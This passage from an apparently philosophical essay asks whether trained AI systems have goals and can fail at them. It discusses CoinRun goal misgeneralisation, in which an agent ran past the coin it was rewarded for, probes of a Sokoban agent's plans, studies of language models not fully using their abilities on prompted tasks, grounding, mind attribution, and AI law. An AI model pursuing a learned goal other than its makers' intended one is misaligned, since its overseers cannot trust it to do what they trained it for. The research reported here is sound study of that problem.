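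The score can also depend on the situations in which we observe the system. Two systems that differ only in their opening move can get very different scores, because that move may lead them into different situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those in *Discovering Agents* might distinguish a system's true goal from one that is only correlated with it in familiar circumstances.

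The measure is also poor at separating ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect an outcome only through an earlier result, it will score at least as high for the earlier result as for the outcome. For example, an alarm clock that can wake a sleeper only by making a noise will score at least as high for making the noise as for waking her. It matters which of these is the goal, because the clock achieves only the first if she sleeps through the noise.

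### Scoring a broken clock

Alarm clocks can be scored on the supposed goal of ringing at the set time each morning, when each can either ring or stay silent. A clock that rings every morning scores 0.69. A clock with a broken hammer never rings, and it also scores 0.69 because it avoids the goal with perfect regularity. The optional minus sign would make its score −0.69, which distinguishes it from the working clock. But a theatre's prop clock built never to ring would also score −0.69, even though it isn't broken.

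If a loose wire makes a clock ring at random on half of all mornings, the clock scores zero. It is clearly malfunctioning, but by this measure there is no evidence that it has a goal. If it rings on nine mornings out of ten, it scores 0.37, and the silent mornings count only as cases where the goal was a poor predictor of behaviour. To call them failures, we have to assume that the clock should have rung, and the formula doesn't include that assumption.

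MacDermott and colleagues designed the measure to find out how strongly behaviour tracks an outcome, so this is not a fault in it. A high score is good evidence about what a system will probably do next. But the broken clock tracks silence as closely as the working clock tracks ringing, so knowing what a system tracks isn't enough to know when it has gone wrong.

The test in *Discovering Agents* does a little better, because it lets us include the process that created the clock. If the manufacturer learned that the hammers were snapping, it would fit stronger ones, whereas the makers of the prop would leave it alone. That difference gives us a reason to say that only the clock with the snapped hammer should have rung. But that reason comes from what the makers would do, and a causal theorist will say that the clock's purpose depended on its makers all along.

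## Experiments on which goal a trained system has

If the hammer in an alarm clock snaps, the manufacturer can say what it was supposed to do, because an engineer designed it. Nobody designs the parts of a trained AI system in that way. Its developers choose the general form of a *neural network*, a large set of numbers that determines how the system turns inputs into outputs, and they choose what counts as doing well. A training program then adjusts the numbers little by little, favouring changes that lead to better results. The developers don't write the resulting behaviour, and they usually can't work it out by looking at the numbers.

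A system's *intended goal* is what its makers meant it to pursue, and its *learned goal* is what training led it to pursue. If pursuing either goal would have produced the same results throughout training, the makers may not notice that the goals differ. The best-known demonstration comes from a simple video game.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained networks to play it by *reinforcement learning*. In this method, a system tries out actions, and the training program makes the actions that lead to more reward more likely. Researchers call such a system an "agent" whether or not it performs actions in the philosopher's sense. The agent's only input was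 the picture on the screen, and it received ten points only for reaching the coin. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, so it couldn't succeed by memorising a few routes. But in every level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the character could reach. The agent kept its skill at getting past monsters and obstacles, but it generally ran straight past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation* and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

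Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much less likely to miss it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever they were. These results are close to what Kenton and colleagues' test for agents requires, since the researchers changed what the actions would achieve, trained again, and got different behaviour. By that test, the agent together with its training was aiming at the coin all along, even though the finished agent ran past it.

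Other descriptions besides "reach the end" also fit the original agent. It might have been heading for the tall wall, or just going right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues gave some levels an end wall that the character could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right.

This system had both an actor and a critic, like some of those that Kenton and colleagues discuss. The critic estimated future reward, and its estimates guided the actor's learning. Langosco and colleagues examined these estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. When the wall was passable, the estimate was typically highest just before the agent went through it. The critic had therefore learned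 to associate reward with the wall, and the actor had learned to go right, although the makers had given the reward for reaching the coin.

### Whether the run was a failure

The theories of function and the behavioural measures give different verdicts on the agent that runs past the coin.

| Account | Has the agent failed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Makers' intentions | Yes | They trained it to get the coin |
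| Selection by training | Undecided | Running right had always led to both the end and the coin |
| Present role | No | Running right contributes to its ability to reach the end, which it did |
| Self-maintenance | No | Neither the coin nor the end helps to keep the agent in being |
| Best behavioural prediction | No | "Keep going right" predicts the run best, and it kept going right |

The same run can fail by one standard and succeed by another without contradiction. A passenger on Davidson's plane to London, Ontario, fails or succeeds depending on which London she wanted. The accounts of the agent's run differ over which standard applies, not over where the agent ran.

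The makers' intentions are less simple than the table suggests. Langosco and colleagues were trying to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation, so an agent that turned back for the coin would have spoiled their demonstration, much as with the theatre's prop clock. A design theorist who says that the agent failed has to appeal to the goal the researchers set by rewarding the coin, not to what they hoped would happen when they moved it.

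Makers may also have no intention that determines whether a system has succeeded. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, not counting runs in which the red line was in its way. This is a failure if the makers wanted lines and a success if they wanted yellow things, but makers who had only thought about yellow lines might not have wanted one more than the other.

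During training, running right earned reward, and reward helped to preserve the agent's tendency to run right. But the training program preserved that tendency, much as a manufacturer keeps making a clock that sells. Training therefore doesn't contradict the self-maintenance account, though it may seem to. Once training is over, the agent's weights are the same whether or not it gets the coin.

Judged by its behaviour, the agent did not fail, but it is harder to say what it succeeded at. "Keep going right" has no final condition, so by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's standard the run was orderly but not purposeful, like a clock's movement. Unlike a clock's hands, though, the agent jumps over obstacles in its way.

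Langosco and colleagues use a formal test to decide whether a run is goal-directed. It compares the explanation that the system was pursuing some goal with the explanation that it was following a fixed rule for responding to what was in front of it. They tried the test on artificial paths through a small grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading efficiently to the wrong place were goal-directed, the same as for paths leading to the right place. For paths that wandered at random until they happened on a familiar route, the probability was only about 0.07. The test can therefore identify competent pursuit of an unintended goal, but the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

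### Why the history may not decide

A historical theorist has a good argument that the agent should have got the coin, because reaching the coin is what earned the reward. If the coin had been in the middle of a training level, the agent would have earned ten points there, and if the level had ended without a coin, it would have earned nothing for reaching the end. So training favoured running right because it led to coins, just as natural selection favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because of the sound they make.

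But the agent got to the coin by reaching the end, so reaching the end wasn't a by-product, as the heart's thump is. A heart pumps blood, which carries oxygen to the brain. At high altitude the brain may get too little oxygen even though the heart is pumping well, and we don't call the heart defective. A historical theorist could say the same about the agent. Its running was for reaching the end and thereby getting the coin. It reached the end but didn't get the coin, because the coin wasn't where it had always been. On this view, the run didn't achieve everything it was for, but nothing in the agent malfunctioned, just as nothing malfunctioned in the alarm clock at the bottom of the pond.

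A harder problem is that the programmers could have awarded the ten points for reaching the end instead, and left the coin there as decoration. In the training levels, the same moves would have earned the same points, so with the same random choices, training could have produced exactly the same network. A historical theorist can still say that one network is for getting coins and the other is for reaching the end, because different things caused their rewards. But the only difference is in a line of the programmers' code that didn't affect how either network developed, and it would be odd to call this a difference in what the agents themselves were pursuing.

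Langosco and colleagues compare this with a problem in working out people's goals from their behaviour. Two goals may call for the same behaviour in every situation someone has faced, and then only a new kind of situation can show which one they have. More training of the same kind doesn't help, and neither does the measure MacDermott and colleagues devised if we apply it only to the training levels. Any way of playing those levels that gets the coin also reaches the end, so the measure gives both goals the same score.

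The same rewards can lead a system to either of two goals, depending on how it learns and what else it sees. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a second kind of agent, which began with the same training levels as the first and then continued to learn in levels where the coin had moved. It received no information about reward in the new levels, but the study reports that it learned to go for the coin.

Langosco and colleagues expect learned goals to be easier to learn than the intended ones, perhaps because they depend on simpler features or because progress towards them comes more often. In one of their mazes, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening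 the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in a corner of the screen, which showed how many it had.

### Reading a plan and changing it

The CoinRun agent's behaviour is consistent with several goals, so it is natural to look for one inside the network. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible, so planning ahead helps. Their agent was "model-free", meaning nobody had built in a simulation of the game for it to plan with.

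For each square of the board, the researchers tested whether the agent's internal activity at the corresponding place could be used to predict if a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. They did the same for the agent's own route. They used *probes*, which are simple programs trained to predict a particular fact from that activity. The probes predicted the agent's future moves far better than similar probes that saw only the board.

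Together, the predictions formed paths from boxes to targets. In some cases the agent seemed to start with an obvious route and replace it with a longer one because the first was blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before moving, the paths predicted its actions more accurately.

A probe can find a pattern that carries information but plays no part in what the system does. Bush and colleagues therefore tested whether changing the patterns would change the agent's behavior. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. Then they altered the agent's internal activity so that the squares on the short route carried the pattern for "never", and the start of the long route carried the pattern for going that way. They counted an attempt as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

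| What they changed, in the last of three layers | Solved by the long route | With random patterns instead |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own route | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| The route of a box | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results were weaker in the first layer, where attempts to change a box's route succeeded 56.2 per cent of the time, compared with 31.5 per cent for random patterns. Overall, though, the results are good evidence that the agent acts on these patterns. In Millikan's terms, they have a consumer, because the rest of the network uses them to choose moves.

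This goes beyond the CoinRun evidence because we can compare the agent's behavior with a result it represented in advance. If its plan takes a box to a target and the box gets stuck on the way, the move has failed by a standard we can find in the agent, rather than one we have to infer from where the box ended up.

Bush and colleagues changed the agent's route, but it still put the boxes on the targets, which was what its makers wanted. The experiment therefore doesn't show how to tell an intended goal from a different learned one. The researchers found signs of planning in a second kind of network and a second game, but they leave open whether agents in general can learn to plan.

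### Failing at a task and not trying

Language models present a different problem, because people give them goals in words. A model that does a task badly may be unable to do it, or it may not be using the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these possibilities by measuring how fully a model uses its abilities to reach a given goal:

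Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

Suppose a model has to build a tower from the two tallest blocks in a set. If choosing blocks at random would give an average height of 15 cm, the model could average 18 cm given how well it measures, and it actually averages 17 cm, its score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its measuring skills allow.

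In the experiments, the models could measure a block any number of times, but each reading was inexact. To find out how well a model could measure, the researchers asked it only to estimate one block's height. They then simulated the towers it would build if its estimates were that accurate and it always chose the blocks it estimated to be tallest.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so. Most of the models fell short of a full score on at least some tasks. They report encouraging one model to "really go for it", which improved its results but not enough to close the gap. Developers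 have since replaced these models, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

The method usefully distinguishes lacking an ability from failing to use it, but it measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained models to keep their answers short and finish quickly. A model that measures each block once might then be failing at the goal in the prompt but succeeding at one it learned in training. As with CoinRun, a low score doesn't show whether this has happened.

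In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined tests of behaviour with probes. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose internal activity researchers can inspect, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a marked square one step at a time. The model did worse on larger grids and grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the destination, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to the look of particular grids.

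The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached its destination. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. If so, this association interfered with the goal given in the prompt.

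Next, they used probes to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. The reconstructed maps were blurred, but on average they placed both the model's position and its destination within two squares of the right place. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right if the reconstructed map had been correct. Many of these mistakes may therefore have come from an inaccurate map rather than a different destination.

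This evidence is weaker than that of Bush and colleagues. There are only four possible moves, and more than one is often right, so some mistakes will fit an inaccurate map by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one, perhaps because the researchers had reduced each blurred location to a single square. The model's choices didn't change when the researchers altered the internal activity at one layer, at the points where their probes had read it. To change the choices, they had to alter every layer at once, and at other points in the text.

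### What the inside can tell us

The CoinRun agent may also have been trying to reach the coin but represented it as being at the end of the level, where it had always been. It would then have behaved exactly like an agent that was only trying to reach the end, but it would have failed by its own aim. Behaviour in the original test can't distinguish these explanations, but a probe of the agent's internal representations might, if it showed where the agent represented the coin.

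The critic's estimates hardly changed when a coin was in view, which suggests that it had not learned to value the coin. But the critic is only part of the system, and the actor didn't follow the critic's estimates when it ran through the wall. So even if we find something inside a system that looks like a goal, we still have to show that it guides what the system does.

A representation of the coin would also not be enough to show that the agent was pursuing the coin. The agent represents monsters too, if it represents anything, and it avoids them. To know whether the agent is trying to reach what it represents or avoid it, we have to know how the rest of the system uses the representation. Bush and colleagues could call what they found a plan because changing it changed their agent's route. If someone found a state in the CoinRun agent that marked one place as its destination, and could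 make the agent run somewhere else by changing that state, we would have a much better reason to say which goal it had.

### Goals that come from training

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that training can give a machine functions and goals in much the way that natural selection gives functions to hearts. Training preserves parameter values because they produce good results, and that history sets a standard that later activity can fail to meet. This offers a reply to the objection that a learned goal, even once we have discovered it, is not really the agent's own.

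A heart has a function but no goals, however, so Butlin needs to explain what else a goal requires. He starts from Dretske's view that a system acts when it has learned to respond to an internal state because of what that state indicates. Butlin thinks this view is too broad, because it includes AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that learned to sort pictures into a thousand categories. A picture of a panda produces an internal pattern in AlexNet that indicates pandas, and this pattern causes the output "panda". Training established that connection because of what the pattern indicates, so AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions. But Butlin thinks AlexNet only performs a function, as a heart does, and isn't trying to achieve anything.

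Butlin attributes the difference to how the system learned. AlexNet's developers used *supervised learning*, in which the training program compares each answer with the correct one. AlexNet's answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, what a system does changes the situation it faces next, and it must learn to make moves whose benefits come only later.

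One common method gives credit to earlier moves by changing the estimated value of a move in proportion to

R + γ × (value of the best next move) − (current value of this move)

*R* is the immediate reward, and γ ("gamma") is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a coin at the end of a corridor is worth 10 points. The system first learns that the last step is worth 10. The step before it brings no immediate reward, but its value rises towards 0.9 × 10, or 9, and the value of the step before that rises towards 8.1. Eventually the system takes the early steps because of where they lead. Butlin calls this sensitivity to *instrumental value*, and he holds that something is an agent only if its outputs come from learning of this kind.

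The CoinRun agent meets Butlin's definition even after its training has finished, because Butlin thinks that what matters is how it came to behave as it does. The definition also requires that the learning process work to promote a particular kind of feedback. Here that feedback came from the coin, which suggests that the agent's goal was to get the coin. On this reading the agent failed at a goal of its own, but the problem of the two reward rules returns, because feedback for reaching the end would have produced the same agent.

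Suppose someone records everything the CoinRun agent does and uses supervised learning to train a second network to copy it. The copy runs past the coin in the same way. Butlin says that the copy isn't an agent, because its training was never sensitive to where its moves would lead. He accepts that Swampman would not be an agent at first either. Supporters of behavioural tests will reject Butlin's conclusion about the copy. Anyone who thinks Swampman could try to cross the road on his first day will think the copy has whatever goal the original has.

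In 2022, Butlin denied that language models trained only to predict the next word are agents, because during that training a model's prediction doesn't affect the text it sees next. But he allowed that a chatbot could become an agent if it learned to choose remarks for their effect on the rest of the conversation. Developers have since used reinforcement learning much more. Bush and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, a language model that acquired its reasoning abilities mainly this way. By Butlin's test, the case for attributing goals is much stronger for a model that learned to complete long tasks, in which each step changes what it has to deal with next, than for one trained only to predict the next word.

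### Whether a model's words are about anything

A goal has to be about something, so a critic might object that nothing in a language model is about coins or anything else outside its text. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued in 1990 that a machine that only manipulates symbols can't give them meaning. He gave the example of someone who knows no Chinese looking up words in a Chinese dictionary and finding only more Chinese words, however long they search.

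In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether the same is true of language models, which work with long lists of numbers called vectors. They distinguish several meanings of "grounding" and argue that the important one is reference, the connection between a representation and what it stands for. Like Dretske and Millikan, they think this connection can depend on history. They argue that some language models have the right history, particularly those that developers have adjusted using people's judgements of their answers.

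Suppose people reward a model for correctly naming the rivers that flow through Vienna. Some internal state may then survive training because it led to correct answers about Vienna, and not just because it helped predict which words usually come next. The state's role would then depend partly on the city itself, even though the model had only received text. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a system doesn't need a body or a camera for its states to refer to the world, and that having both would not be enough.

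They don't conclude that models understand anything or have minds. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) objects that if reference is supposed to explain models' success, we should ask whether they could have done just as well without it. This is a fair question, but the argument from history doesn't depend on the answer being no. A state might have come to refer to Vienna through training even if another kind of model could have given the same answers.

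A more serious difficulty is that human judgements can leave the content of a state undecided, just as the coin's position did. The people who judge a model's answers reward the ones they believe are true, which are usually the ones that are true. If the judges were never wrong during training, a state that tracked the facts would have earned the same reward as one that tracked their beliefs.

### Whether there is a goal to find

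In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) think researchers who look for a system's real goal are making a mistake. In their view, a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a system fits the model an observer has chosen. They ask what it would mean for a mouse to want a piece of cheese. It might want this piece or any piece, now or later, and might or might not be satisfied with cream cheese. We can always add another detail to the description of a goal, and it is hard to say in general which details belong to the mouse's goal.

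They also doubt that we can find a system's goals by looking inside it. Different systems may pursue the same goal in very different ways, and a system's goal may depend partly on the world outside it. For example, a mouse could be searching for cheese while being aware only of searching for something yellow. They cite research suggesting that real mice track their progress through a task and needn't represent the goal explicitly to reach it.

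To support their case, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks. They then trained another program to tell from a network's stored numbers which task the network had learned, and the program did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in a network. But this is weak evidence against the work on Sokoban, because Bush and colleagues studied one network's activity as it played and tested their interpretation by changing that activity, rather than comparing the stored numbers of many networks. Sorting points into two groups is also a doubtful example of having a goal, and on Butlin's view it isn't one.

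The Sokoban experiment also answers part of the more general objection. Bush and colleagues chose which facts about the future to look for, and other observers might have chosen differently. But they didn't decide whether the agent would take the long route when they changed the pattern. Similarly, Langosco and colleagues thought of the question about the wall, but the agent ran through it 114 times regardless of how anyone interprets its behavior.

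The point about detail is harder to answer. The test with the passable wall ruled out "go to the wall", but it would take another test to separate "keep going right" from "get as far as possible from the start". There may be no single description that fits the results of every test we could invent.

People's goals are often indefinite too. A woman who goes out for cheese may never have considered whether cream cheese would do. If she comes home with cream cheese, there may be no fact about whether she succeeded, but if she comes home with nothing, she has failed. A goal can be vague about marginal cases and still determine success or failure in most others. This defends the idea that trained systems have goals, but it helps less with the original CoinRun agent. Whether that agent was after the coin or the end of the level is central to its goal, because the answer determines whether the run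 was a failure.

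## How people and the law ascribe purposes to machines

Most people who say that a robot vacuum cleaner wants to get back to its dock have only watched it for a few seconds. They haven't moved the dock to see what happens, as Langosco and colleagues moved the coin. Since at least the 1940s, psychologists have studied what prompts such remarks. Their experiments can help show whether people who ascribe a goal to something must also think that it has a mind. They can't show whether a machine has a goal, because a remark can be false even if it comes naturally.

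### The triangle that couldn't get out

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel made a film of about two and a half minutes by moving pieces of cardboard slightly between exposures. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. Heider and Simmel showed it to 34 women students and asked them to write down what happened.

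Only one student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even that student slipped into calling the large triangle "he". The other 33 described living things, usually people, though two saw birds. All of them reported that the large triangle was shut up in the house and tried to get out. They saw a failed attempt, although the triangle was a piece of cardboard and wasn't attempting anything.

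A second group of 36 was told to treat the shapes as people. Half said two men were fighting over a woman, and 35 used words such as "aggressive" or "bully" for the large triangle. These answers are weaker evidence about what prompts people to see purposes, because the group was also asked why the two triangles fought. The third group, of 44, saw the film backwards. All but two again described human actions, but their stories varied much more. In one, the large triangle was a prisoner whose executioner had come for him.

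Heider and Simmel said they were studying how people's interpretations depend on what they see, not whether the interpretations are correct. In their summary of the film they wrote that the large triangle "seems to try to get out", explaining that a purely geometrical description would be too complicated to follow. This is much like Dennett's reason for taking the intentional stance towards a robot. But describing something as if it had a goal can be convenient because of someone else's plan. Heider and Simmel positioned the triangle, and it would have stayed where they put it even if the door had come unstuck.

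### Why the chicken crossed the road

Infants can't describe a film, so psychologists measure how long they look at it. In a habituation study, an infant watches the same event until she loses interest, and then sees new events. If she looks longer at one of them, she probably didn't expect it.

*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) used this method with simple moving shapes. The infants repeatedly saw a small circle jump over a barrier to reach a larger circle. The researchers then removed the barrier. The infants looked longer when the small circle still jumped than when it went straight to the larger one, although the jump was the familiar movement. They seemed to expect the circle to take the sensible route to its goal.

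The title credits one-year-olds with taking the intentional stance, but members of the same team later argued for a more modest interpretation. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) compares two explanations of why the chicken crossed the road, "to get to the other side" and "it wanted to be on the other side". Only the second mentions the chicken's mind. The paper argues that infants begin with the first kind, which children later extend into explanations that refer to mental states.

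If this is right, people can see a movement as being for something before they have a concept of mind, which fits Korsgaard's view. However, we can't tell from looking times whether an infant thinks that the circle *wants* to reach the other circle or only that its movement is *for* reaching it. And learning about purposes before minds wouldn't show that purposes don't depend on minds. A causal theorist could say that every purpose comes from a mind, even if infants don't know it.

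### Asking about robots and chatbots

Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, gave 106 Italian speakers 34 short stories about iCub, a robot with a childlike face, each told in three photographs. Each story came with two explanations, one mechanical, such as calibration, and one mental, such as curiosity. Participants moved a slider towards the explanation they found more plausible, and their answers were scored from 0 (completely mechanical) to 100 (completely mental).

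The average was 40.73. The researchers point out that this is significantly above zero, but nobody could have scored below zero, and people who moved the slider at random would have averaged about 50. The differences between the stories are more informative. One story averaged 78 and another 10, although the robot and its expression were the same in both. The difference must have come from what the robot was doing, where it was, or how the explanations were worded.

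Of the 89 people who knew nothing about robots, 62 had average scores on the mechanical side of the scale and 27 on the mental side. Their individual answers tended towards the ends of the scale, so they weren't simply unsure. Marchesi and colleagues add that people may only be treating a robot as if it had mental states, and that they can take the intentional stance towards it without it having "true intentionality".

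For our question, the main weakness of the questionnaire is that it has no option for explaining an action by its purpose without mentioning a mental state. Someone who thinks that iCub reached out in order to grasp a cup, but has no view about its mind, must choose between an explanation that mentions a desire and one that mentions a motor. *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, a successor to the questionnaire, acknowledges that treating mental and mechanical explanations as opposites is only an assumption.

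Researchers who study conversational AI ask people more directly about minds. Their usual framework comes from a survey in which people judged the mental abilities of 13 entities, including a baby, a robot and God. The answers varied along two dimensions: *experience*, which covers abilities such as feeling fear, and *agency*, which covers abilities such as planning. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reviews later research and concludes that people see some degree of mind in AI systems, but less experience than agency. People therefore seem to accept that something might plan without feeling. In one survey cited in the review, 10 per cent of people thought that ChatGPT was sentient.

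What people say about a system also depends on how others have described it to them. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 470 people to watch a video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. Participants then rated the extent to which the models had each of 40 mental capacities, including the ability to have intentions. Presenting the models as companions affected the ratings. The videos didn't change the models, so the difference between the groups can't reflect a difference in what the models intend.

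According to *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026), the same person may see a mind in an AI system in one context and deny it in another. The paper also cites work on robots in which most indirect signs that people saw a mind did not match what they said when asked directly. These signs included how people predicted the robot's behaviour and how they responded to the "Sally-Anne" test, which asks where someone will look for an object that was moved while she was away. Brain imaging gives another reason not to rely only on what people say. *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition*, a review, describes a study in which brain areas for thinking about other minds responded to human partners but not to a robot or a computer program.

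People can probably predict a machine's behavior by ascribing a goal to it without believing that it has a mind. This doesn't show that they mean the ascription literally. Searle would compare them to someone who says her lawn is thirsty.

One way to tell whether people mean such descriptions literally is to ask whether they would take them back. A student who wrote that the triangle wanted to get out would presumably admit, if pressed, that it was cardboard and wanted nothing. The owner of an alarm clock that didn't ring at eight would still say that it had really failed, though she might well take back "it was trying to wake me". If so, ordinary speakers treat failure as literal in cases where they treat wanting and trying as figures of speech. That supports Korsgaard's description of how we talk about clocks, but it leaves open whether the standard by which we judge the clock comes from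 its organisation or from its owner.

### Intended purposes and defective products

Article 3(12) of the European Union's AI Act defines an AI system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends. The provider is, roughly, the firm that puts the system on the market under its own name. The definition refers to the firm's instructions, sales material and technical documents, so an engineer's private intentions for the system don't count.

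The EU AI Act's definition of "intended purpose" is a version of the design theory of function, with the provider's written materials as evidence. The purpose belongs to a person or firm, and an owner who finds a new use for the system doesn't change what its provider intended. The Act leaves open whether the system has objectives too. Its definition of an AI system mentions "explicit or implicit objectives", and recital 12 in its preamble says that these may differ from the intended purpose in a specific context. That resembles the difference between a learned goal and an intended one, although the Act doesn't say what makes an objective the system's.

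European law judges whether a product is defective by its safety, without relying on either notion of a goal. Under a 1985 directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect. The directive that replaces it for products reaching the market after 9 December 2026 keeps this test, also treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety required by law, and expressly covers software. Courts applying the new directive must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety.

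An alarm clock whose battery catches fire fails this test because it is less safe than the public may fairly expect. The court doesn't need to know what the clock's goal was, and the manufacturer can't defend itself by saying that it never intended the battery to be any safer. A clock that merely stays silent would usually pass, because the test concerns safety and other rules deal with goods that don't work. The standard comes from the public's fair expectations, not from the maker's plans or from how the clock's parts fit together. Someone who thinks that all of a machine's standards are borrowed from people can accept this, but it shows that a standard can come from people without being what any particular person intended.

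### Risky agents without intentions

Some areas of law depend on what someone intended. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. Suppose someone asks a language model to list a politician's crimes, and it invents several. If the model has no intentions, it can't have known or been reckless, and perhaps nobody is liable.

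In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that people shouldn't escape liability in this way by using a machine. They hold that today's AI programs don't have intentions as humans do, and they propose two ways for the law to deal with this. One is to ascribe an intention to a program, whether or not it exists, by presuming that the program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. The other is to ignore intentions and ask whether the people who designed, trained or used the program took reasonable care.

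American courts already treat someone who knows that harm is substantially certain to follow from her act as if she had wanted it. They interpret a contract by what a reasonable person would take the parties to mean, whatever they privately meant. Ayres and Balkin explain why the law sometimes does consider people's state of mind. If honest mistakes could make speakers liable, people might be afraid to say things that are true and useful. A program has no such fear and no liberty to protect, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to protect it with a test based on its state of mind.

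"The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions" compares a language model that produces defamatory statements with a defectively designed product rather than a careless journalist, because the model doesn't check sources before publishing. Under this approach, its designers would have to choose training material carefully, test the model and filter its output. A person who used the model to produce lies about a politician would still face the ordinary rules of defamation, because she does have intentions. The paper calls programs "agents" only in the sense that they act on behalf of people, and it is those people whom the law holds responsible.

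Other lawyers want the law to focus more on the machine itself. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose a list of factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person. They draw on experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and developed strategies. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) describe their proposal as a "legal fiction" for tracing who is to blame. A legal fiction can be useful without being true, so a court could adopt one without deciding whether machines have goals.

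### A definition that machines can meet

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention in a way that some machines could satisfy. Under their definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome.

In one example, Alice waters her plants and they grow. Suppose that growth is worth 10 points to her and watering costs her 1. Watering gives her 9 points and doing nothing gives her 0. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, doing nothing would give her 10, which is at least as good as 9, so she intended them to grow. Now suppose that watering also wets the path, which doesn't matter to her. If the path were certain to get wet anyway, doing nothing would still give her 0, which is worse than 9, so she didn't intend to wet it.

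When someone acts for several reasons, guaranteeing one outcome may not be enough to make the alternative as good. Alice might give to charity to help people, impress her friends and pay less tax, and only all three together might be worth the money. The full definition therefore allows a set of outcomes, but only as large a set as is needed to make the alternative as good. This excludes the charity's newsletter, which she also receives.

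The definition refers to what an agent believes and values, which is hard to determine for a trained network. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which an experimenter guarantees an outcome and sees whether the system changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree for a system that always does what is best by its own measure, however its surroundings change, and changes its behaviour only when it has something to gain. Real systems only approximate these conditions. They apply the test to the two kinds of CoinRun agent and to GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's leading language model.

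| System | Outcome guaranteed | Did its behaviour change? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent trained with the coin at the end | Getting the coin | No, it ran on to the end | Not intended |
| CoinRun agent trained with coins in many places | Getting the coin | Yes, it stopped heading for the end | Intended |
| GPT-4, advising a user with a suspected heart attack | An ambulance is coming | Yes, it stopped urging a call for help and discussed aspirin | Intended |
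| GPT-4, told to make a user say "banana" | The user says "banana" | Yes, it stopped hinting | Intended |
| The same | The user says "apple" | No, it went on hinting | Not intended |

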